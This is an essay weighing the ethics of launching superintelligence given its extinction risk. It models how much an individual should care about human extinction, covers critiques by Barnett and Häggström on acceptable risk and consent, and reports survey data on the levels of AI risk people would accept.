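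Johnston proposes a fairer test. Suppose everyone you love is in a prison that a bomb will destroy within the hour. You can free them to live normal lives, but humanity will then die out once they are dead. He adjusts the case so that the number of lives alone doesn't decide it, and admits he doesn't know what he would choose. He also warns against saying that a life has value only if valuable lives follow it. On that view, because humanity will end someday, the last generation's lives would be worthless, and so would their parents' lives, and so on back to the first humans.

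Roman Altshuler offers another explanation in *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*. He argues that we are calm about our own deaths because we have always known we will die and have chosen our projects accordingly. One lifetime is too short for much of what we want, so we join in work that others will finish. The fair comparison for news of human extinction would be immortals suddenly learning that they were going to die, which would probably wreck their plans too. If Altshuler is right, our concern for humanity's future is partly a substitute for the longer life that superintelligence might provide. A woman who expected to live for 1,400 years could finish more of her work herself, so she might rely less on strangers to continue it.

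Scheffler doubts that an endless life would be worth having, because he thinks love, work and achievement get their value from the fact that our lives end. But as John Danaher notes in an essay for the technology-ethics institute IEET, this argument applies only to people who cannot die. Accidents would still kill people after a successful launch, so the argument doesn't count against the long life that Bostrom describes.

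Scheffler also thinks that we fear death both because it deprives us of future goods and because it extinguishes us. According to a blogger's reading notes, *Kolodny, Niko* (2014), Kolodny argued that fear of being extinguished, unlike fear of deprivation, could not be an egoistic reason. If so, that fear might be reasonable but still not count in a selfish calculation.

### How extinction could harm her more

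The woman would lose her family, her friends and her work whether she died alone or in an extinction, because she would never see them again either way. The 40 years already include the time she would have spent with them. One grim advantage of extinction is that nobody would be left to grieve for her.

Her children's deaths would be terrible for them, and she may care about their lives as much as her own. But she should also count what they could gain. If she has two children who can each expect 70 more years, the three of them have 180 years at stake and would have 4,200 after a successful launch. Counting all three equally lowers the threshold for acceptable risk only from 97 to 96 percent. So loving people who would share the benefits of a launch is a poor reason to accept much less risk than she would for herself.

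Expecting the end is a separate harm, which she suffers while still alive. If worry made each of nine years of waiting a tenth worse, she would lose a little under one year of good life. She would lose it whether or not the launch later failed, so it doesn't make extinction itself any worse than dying alone. Most people also seem to bear a moderate risk fairly well. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), the median American surveyed put the chance of extinction this century at 5 percent, and the median Chinese respondent put it at 15 percent. Neither country resembles the one in James's novel, although people might react very differently if extinction were certain.

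Suppose a failed launch made everyone infertile instead of killing them. Even if despair made the woman's remaining 40 years half as good, they would be worth 20 ordinary years to her, which is better than dying at once. From a purely selfish standpoint, Scheffler's infertile world is worse than dying alone today only if despair makes living worse than being dead.

The remaining possible difference is what happens to her unfulfilled wishes. Nagel thought something could be a misfortune for a person who never finds out about it, as when friends betray him behind his back. If so, events after her death might also harm her. She may want her grandchildren to be born, her research to lead somewhere or her language to survive. These wishes could still come true if she died in a car crash, but extinction would defeat them all. Even a sudden extinction could therefore be worse for her than dying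 alone. Epicurus would reject this idea, as would anyone who thinks only experiences can make a life go better or worse.

### Putting a number on the penalty

Suppose extinction is as bad for her as losing her 40 years plus an extra harm worth k times as much. A failed launch then counts as minus 40k years instead of zero. Launching beats never launching when

(1 − x) × 1,400 − x × 40k > 40

which rearranges to

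x < (1,400 − 40)/(1,400 + 40k)

If k is 1, extinction is twice as bad for her as dying alone, and the threshold is about 94 percent (1,360/1,440). If k is 25, the threshold falls to about 57 percent (1,360/2,400). The table applies the same penalty to some of the earlier, less favorable versions of the gamble.

| Version of the gamble | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 5 | k = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years equal, long life certain after a safe launch | 97% | 94% | 85% | 57% |
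| Power function, exponent 0.74 | 93% | 87% | 68% | 33% |
| Only a 10% chance of the long life after a safe launch | 77% | 63% | 36% | 12% |
| Bounded function, scale of 40 years | 37% | 23% | 9% | 2% |

A modest penalty hardly matters if she stands to gain 1,400 equally valuable years, but it matters much more if she doubts she would get them or puts little value on the later ones.

The penalty also lengthens the best wait before launch. With Bostrom's death rate, a starting risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 5 percent a year, a k of 1 adds only about half a year. A k of 25 extends the wait from nine years to about 20, by which time the risk has fallen to 18 percent.

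The formula assumes that humanity survives if nobody launches. Suppose instead that humanity had a 10 percent chance of dying out by the end of the woman's natural life, and that a successful launch would remove this danger. At a k of 25, the threshold would rise from 57 to 61 percent. A person who dreads extinction therefore has some reason to want superintelligence if they think it would protect humanity from other disasters.

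### What would make k large

A thought experiment in Scheffler's lectures can help her find her own k. He imagines choosing between dying sooner, with humanity surviving long afterward, and living longer as the only human on Earth. He would choose without hesitation to die sooner. But he admits that this is mainly because he sees little point in living alone, and that he would rather die than live on alone even if everyone else was going to die either way.

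Kolodny suggested a variant that removes the loneliness. You can die sooner so that humanity survives, or live to old age and have humanity die out when you do. If the woman would give up ten of her 40 years to save humanity in this variant, her k is 0.25. If she would give up all 40, it is at least 1. A k of 25 means she would die today to prevent a 4 percent chance of humanity dying out at the end of her natural life. Some people might make that sacrifice, but most of them would probably do it for humanity's sake, not their own.

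It is hard to justify a k much above 1 by appealing only to her own good. On the strongest version of Scheffler's claim, extinction would destroy the value of everything she has done so far. She has lived for 33 years, so losing their value would be a harm of 33 years, which makes k about 0.8 and the threshold 95 percent. Even this overstates the harm, because extinction can't change the fact that she enjoyed a childhood summer or felt relief when a pain stopped.

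For k to reach 25, something that happens after her death would have to harm her as much as losing a thousand good years. Unfulfilled wishes would have to harm her even though she never learns of them, and her wish for humanity to continue would have to count 25 times as much as everything she could do or enjoy in the rest of her life. This might conceivably be true of someone who has given her whole life to a people or a cause. In most cases, a very high k is better understood as a judgment about the value of future people, which can be an excellent, though unselfish, reason to refuse the gamble.

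### Children as insurance against death

The economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner have modeled how a concern for descendants separates the two risks. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, suppose that a person has a constant chance m of dying each year and that humanity has a constant chance M of going extinct. They leave out every other reason to discount the future. A purely selfish person gives next year a weight of

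(1 − m) × (1 − M)

compared with this year. If both risks are 1 percent, the weight is about 98 percent, and it makes no difference to her which of them might kill her.

Now suppose she values the whole of her family line and cares about her descendants' consumption as much as her own. Births at a rate b replace family members who die, so the weight becomes

(1 − m) × (1 − M) × (1 + b)

If births equal deaths, m and b cancel out and only 1 − M is left. Having children insures the family against the death of any one member, but nothing insures it against extinction. Growiec and Prettner also consider the standpoint of a gene, from which children only partly offset a parent's death because each child inherits only half of that parent's genes.

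This matters for trades like the ones Jones considers. Suppose a new technology cuts individual mortality from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent but raises extinction risk from 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent. The selfish person's chances of survival barely change. But if births still only balance deaths, the family's expected future shrinks from 100 years to 67.

But the insurance doesn't extend the woman's life. If she dies, her daughter's breakfast benefits her only if she cares about her daughter. Growiec and Prettner describe this as altruism. Their model is about how impatient people are, so it gives no estimate of k.

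The paradox in their title is that a greater danger of extinction can weaken the incentive to prevent it, because people who doubt there will be a future see less value in investing in it. Cutting an annual extinction risk from 2 percent to 1 lengthens the family's expected future from 50 years to 100, while cutting it from 10 percent to 9 adds only about one year. But this result depends on the danger returning every year. In Bostrom's simple model a launch happens only once, so removing a percentage point of risk adds 14 years to the woman's life expectancy whether the risk starts at 90 percent or 10.

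### How people judge extinction

Experiments suggest that most people don't think of extinction as a special kind of disaster unless prompted. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99 percent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99 to 100 percent was the larger loss, because it would also destroy humanity's future. In their version, a catastrophe kills nobody, 80 percent of humanity or everyone. Among participants who ranked these outcomes in the expected order, only 23 percent of the British sample and 19 percent of the American one thought the step from 80 to 100 percent was the larger loss.

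We can translate these answers into a rough penalty. If every death is equally bad, the last step can be the larger loss only if extinction itself is at least as bad as the deaths of a further 60 percent of humanity. For one person, that would be a k of 0.6. The answers of about three quarters of the British participants therefore imply a k below 0.6, which would put the basic threshold at 95 percent or higher. But the participants were judging how bad the outcome was overall, not how bad it would be for them.

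Their judgments also changed with the scenario. When the catastrophe left people infertile instead of killing them, much as in James's novel, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose to 47 percent in Britain and 29 percent in the United States, although the American increase could have been due to chance. When participants read that survivors would eventually have a future better than today in every way, the shares rose to 77 and 67 percent. Schubert and colleagues concluded that people normally think first of the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term future.

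Coleman and colleagues' surveys show a similar mixture of concern and detachment. Between 66 and 70 percent of each sample said extinction within the next century would be bad, and 7 to 9 percent said it would be good. Americans ranked preventing it as a lower priority than healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The reasons respondents endorsed most strongly for thinking it bad were the loss of human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. The first two are not part of narrow self-interest, and a quick extinction need not involve much pain.

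Neither team asked people to compare dying alone with dying in human extinction. Kolodny's variant would make a better survey question, because people would have to say how many of their own remaining years they would give up to keep humanity from dying with them.

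## Whether a bet that suits individuals may be made for everyone

If the woman of 33 has weighed all this and would accept a 20 percent risk of catastrophe, that settles what she should want for herself. But launching the AI would also risk the lives of eight billion other people, many of whom would refuse the gamble, and her willingness to take it doesn't give anyone the right to impose it on them.

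### Adding up years

Bostrom's simplest model adds up everyone's years of life and ignores who gets them. As the LessWrong reader objected, it therefore rates a bet with a 97 percent chance of killing everyone the same as a plan certain to kill 97 percent of people to benefit the rest.

The reader anticipated attempts to find a relevant difference. If singling people out seems unfair, we can choose the survivors by lottery. If the lottery would split families, we can draw whole groups of relatives and friends, but the killing is still horrible after each change.

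Bostrom's later models lower the percentage but don't remove the problem. In the main example of the timing rule, the best launch date is nine years away and still carries a 32 percent risk. If we count only existing people's expected years, launching then is equivalent to killing about 2.1 billion of those still alive.

Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores distribution. He added that a lottery gives everyone the same chance but leaves very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to even when the chances were fair. That is true, but inequality can't be the main thing wrong with the killing. If it were, killing the remaining 3 percent too would be an improvement, because everyone would then be equal.

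He also pointed out that the model gives every additional year the same value. Correcting this doesn't help much, because under the power function with an exponent of 0.74, killing 90 percent of people would still be acceptable in the model.

His distinction between killing people and allowing technology to advance is more promising. "Allowing" is a fairly good description of what a government does when it declines to ban superintelligence, but not of what the developers do. A company that launches a system with a known 32 percent chance of killing everyone is doing more than allowing something to happen. Many legal systems punish people who knowingly expose others to a serious risk of death, even if they hope nobody gets hurt.

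The lottery would seem much less horrible if everyone in it had volunteered, since we usually let adults take large risks with their own lives. The reader's comparison therefore does not weaken the selfish case for gambling. But increasing the total years of life is clearly not enough to justify forcing the gamble on people who would refuse it.

### What existing people want

The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that a count of QALYs misses some of what existing people want. They want their children to be happy, they don't want the world to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Another critic likewise objected to the paper's subtitle, "Mundane Considerations for Existing People", because existing people also care about humanity's future, which the analysis leaves out.

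One reader pointed out that many people, religious or not, find biological immortality repellent. A successful launch could give such a person centuries of life in a society they would never have chosen, and this would count as a great benefit in the model.

Bostrom agreed that people have preferences of this kind, but he defended studying the person-affecting view by itself. He suggested it might be one faction in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly in which each moral theory has seats in proportion to its plausibility. His earlier papers had studied the impersonal view by itself, and he asked whether his critics would condemn those too.

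This is a good defense of doing the analysis but a weaker defense of how Bostrom presents it. One commenter suspected that a faction of Bostrom's parliament had staged a coup, because the other factions would have insisted on clearer warnings. Häggström calls the paper's statement of its limits a "deniability clause" and thinks Bostrom must take responsibility for publishing this half of the analysis now and leaving the other half to a future that may never come.

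Some critics unfairly called the person-affecting view sociopathic. A defender replied that people who devote much of their lives to helping others sincerely hold it, because they doubt that creating new happy people is altruistic while existing people suffer. The view also gives a stranger abroad as much weight as a neighbor, which, as Bostrom noted, is far more than voters and governments usually give foreigners.

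If the launch comes in nine years, about 1.2 billion children will be born before it. Few of them would have been born if we had chosen differently, so on a strict version of the view their interests don't count today. But hardly anyone would excuse a killing because the victim had not been conceived when the killer planned it.

### Whether people care about the distant future

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, thinks the critics exaggerate how much people care about posterity. He points out that birth rates are falling almost everywhere, that people heavily discount the future when they manage their money, and that nearly all political debate is about people alive today. Even concern about climate change, he says, has lost out to the demand for cheap fossil fuels. If most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends,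 satisfying their preferences will be much the same as improving the lives of people who already exist.

One of Bostrom's opponents replied that governments plan climate policy decades ahead and store nuclear waste for centuries. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on people alive today and, by running up debts, may even take more from future generations than they give. The opponent accepted that people care less about future generations than about themselves, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

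The opponent is right about that difference. A couple who don't want children may still want humanity to continue. A driver may care about the climate and keep driving because one car has no noticeable effect. Barnett's evidence shows that most people won't give up much for the distant future, but it doesn't show that they would give up nothing.

Even a modest concern for the future could greatly change the best launch date. In the nine-year example, people willing to give up a tenth of their expected years for later generations could wait almost 22 years, which would reduce the risk at launch from 32 percent to 16. Barnett's argument therefore supports a date close to the selfish one only if people care almost nothing about the future.

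### Barnett's case for speed

Barnett also argues that we should give the distant future little weight because we can't predict it. Experts disagree about what a housing policy will do over 20 years, and nobody would start a devastating war for its supposed benefits over the next billion years. He thinks AI policy should likewise rest on effects we can foresee, such as better medicine and greater prosperity for the billions of people now alive.

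Barnett adds that the argument of *Astronomical Waste* applies better to an asteroid than to AI. An asteroid could end all civilization on Earth, while AIs that killed us might build a civilization of their own and spread through the galaxy. Human extinction would then be a disaster for eight billion people, but not necessarily a loss of nearly all future value. He thinks that anyone who still considers it such a loss is probably favoring the human species for its own sake.

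Commenters objected that Barnett had given no evidence that an AI civilization would be as valuable as a human one. AIs might not be conscious, or might not care about anything we think worthwhile. Barnett answered that their civilization could just as easily be better than ours, so we should suspend judgment. But this defense requires the possibilities to balance almost perfectly. Bostrom estimated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of ten million years. If we expected an AI civilization to be just 1 percent less valuable than a human one, the same reduction would still be worth a delay of 100,000 years. Barnett's doubts about long-range prediction are a better answer to such numbers.

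Barnett's position is less extreme than the word "acceleration" suggests. He would accept a one-year delay if it reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay for one point. Counting only existing people supports both judgments. At the current death rate, about 62 million people would die during a one-year delay, while a ten-point reduction in risk would save about 820 million lives in expectation. About 620 million would die during a ten-year delay (Barnett says nearly a billion), while a one-point reduction would save about 82 million in expectation.

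Barnett admits that his case depends largely on the risk being low. If the risk is 10 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, the timing rule with today's actual death rate favors launching at once. At 20 percent, it favors waiting about six years, after allowing for an aging population. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, who was more worried about the risk, thought a delay of around ten years probably made sense even for people who cared only about those now alive.

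Barnett also doubts that waiting would make AI much safer. Aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safe because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He expects AI to improve in the same way, and today's models have become better at following instructions as companies have released them. However, engineers could learn from plane crashes because most people were not on board, and if an AI launch caused human extinction, no one would be left to learn from it.

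### Häggström's demand for consent

*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) describes a taxi driver waiting with three passengers at an opening drawbridge. He offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carries a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Häggström writes that Sam Altman has asked very few, if any, of his eight billion fellow humans for permission to risk their lives.

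The Manhattan Project is a precedent for risking everyone's lives without asking them. During the project, three physicists examined whether a nuclear explosion could set fire to the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, but their report called further work "highly desirable". The first test went ahead in July 1945.

Häggström asks for democratic consent from the population as a whole, because he does not think we can simply borrow the rule of informed consent from medicine. If every person affected had a veto, almost no large project could proceed, and the technological progress that made us rich would have stopped long ago. If some people have no veto, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks we shouldn't call the arrangement informed consent, because those people can't opt out. Democratic consent would require elections in which AI risk was a central issue and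 voters understood it well, and Häggström observes that we have neither.

In his 2026 reply to Bostrom, he concedes that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he might find excessive. But he thinks "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" is a reasonable minimum before anyone takes the most momentous step in history. He finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom's paper doesn't mention consent. He also says his 2025 paper insisted on informed consent, although that paper concluded that the concept was poorly suited to the problem.

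A world majority is a much harder test than a national election. Americans are about 4 percent of humanity, so even a president who won by promising a launch would have no mandate from the other 96 percent. Nobody has a way to hold a world referendum, although large surveys in many countries could give a rough idea of the result.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent today and falls by 5 percent a year, and each adult in such a vote is purely selfish and chooses the launch date that suits them best. On the mortality curve used for the age comparisons, the middle voter, aged a little over 40, would want to wait about 18 years, when the risk would be 20 percent. Waiting 17 years would give the whole population the most expected life, so majority rule would change the date very little if people cared only about their own years. It matters mainly because real voters also care about other things.

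Even if a solid majority voted for the launch, the roughly 2.4 billion people under 18 would have had no vote, and they would want the longest wait. Adults who voted against the launch would face the same danger as those who voted for it. Häggström's proposal makes a launch more legitimate, but it can't give dissenters the choice a heart patient has.

Other dangerous industries use a compromise between giving each person a veto and asking for no consent at all. *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a comparison by the European think tank CFG, found that government agencies commonly set acceptable levels of risk for nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, weighing benefits against possible harm. Häggström also wants developers to have to prove before release that the risk is small, instead of leaving critics to prove that it is large. An agency of this kind could refuse a launch on behalf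 of people who can't judge the evidence themselves. But it would normally answer to only one country, while a failed launch would kill people in every country.

### Deaths caused by waiting

People who die during a delay haven't consented to it either. An 85-year-old man who wants to take the risk might die because younger voters preferred to wait. If developers need his permission to risk his life, he may ask why governments don't need it to block a treatment that could save him.

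Barnett argues that people who pause AI would be harming him. He says that if someone blocks a cure for cancer and he then dies of cancer, it makes no difference to him whether they call it a harm or a "foregone benefit". A commenter replied that nobody sues a scientist for retiring a year before he would have discovered the cure, but people do sue a factory whose pollution gave them cancer. Barnett answered that a pause is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head to stop an operation.

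Holding a gun to the surgeon's head is a good comparison for a government banning a drug that endangers only the people who choose to take it, but a poor one for stopping an AI launch. If the operation had a 20 percent chance of killing everyone in the hospital, we would want somebody to stop the surgeon and wouldn't blame that person for the patient's disease. A sick person has a strong claim to help, but usually not to help that puts unwilling people in great danger.

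That claim can still justify some danger. In many countries ambulances may drive through red lights, which slightly endangers other people for the patient's sake. Suppose a passenger in Häggström's taxi is having a heart attack and will die unless the car jumps the gap at once. If the jump has a 1 percent risk of killing all four people in the car, it causes 0.04 deaths on average and prevents one. Refusing would seem callous. At a risk above 25 percent, the jump would on average kill more people than it saved. The driver should ask the others in either case, but they have a much better reason to refuse at the higher risk.

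Waiting is also easier to reverse. If voters choose a delay and later regret it, they can end it, but nobody can undo a failed launch. Ending the delay doesn't help those who have died in the meantime, though, unless someone can revive them. Requiring majority consent therefore favors the young over the old, because it makes delay the default. The people likely to die during that delay have a strong claim to faster medical research and good brain preservation.

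### How much risk people say they would accept

The most relevant survey is the Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, for which University of Queensland researchers questioned 933 Australians. Its technical report dates from November 2025, according to UQ's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026). Half of the respondents would not accept even a 1 percent risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and living 20 years longer, according to Noetel's *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

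Judging by life expectancy alone, someone with 40 years left should accept a risk of up to 33 percent for 20 more years, and these Australians were also offered a solution to climate change. Half of them refused a risk less than a thirtieth as large. They may have been thinking of other people's lives or of future generations, or they may not have believed in the benefits. Some people also refuse to trade lives for benefits, however small the risk or large the benefit. Their refusal doesn't show that they don't value their own later years, but a government that launched AI at a 20 or 30 percent risk of extinction could hardly claim to be giving people what they want.

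Noetel also reports that 80 percent of respondents would support postponing advanced AI for ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. If a successful launch gives people 1,400 years, waiting is slightly worse for the average person, who could expect about 1,300 years instead of 1,330 from launching at once. If success adds only 20 years, waiting is slightly better, at about 58 expected years against 57. Most respondents could therefore have been following their own interests if they imagined fairly modest benefits.

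Self-interest is less likely to explain their support for longer delays. A majority supported waiting even 50 years, which is longer than most respondents over 40 would live. They can't have given much weight to the chance that superintelligence would save them from old age. But as far as Noetel's account shows, the questions about delay didn't mention that chance, and some people might have answered differently if they had.

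Ninety-four percent of the survey's respondents expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where Noetel puts the risk of death at one in 30 million per flight. If catastrophe risk started at 50 percent and fell by 5 percent a year, it would take about 320 years to fall that low, by which time everyone now alive would be dead. The respondents probably meant only that AI should be very safe, without considering what people might lose by waiting. Only 23 percent trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, so even people who find the odds acceptable may not want those companies to make the bet.

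National security experts are also uneasy, although the benefit they were asked about was national power. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026) describes a September survey of professionals, including former US under secretaries and retired flag officers. A majority put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate for global leadership in AI. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, supported the survey. The majority includes respondents who put the risk exactly at their limit, so the survey doesn't show that most respondents wanted to stop.

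In 2023 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each of us has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction we would accept from continued AI development. He put his at 2 percent, and thought the risk worth taking because AI might save us from other threats to our survival. Häggström won't name his figure, but he says it is far below the current risk, which he puts well into double digits.

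Häggström also warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 percent risk of extinction, humanity would more likely than not be extinct after 35 of them. Several companies release new models every year, so any limit the public agreed to would have to cover all of their releases together.
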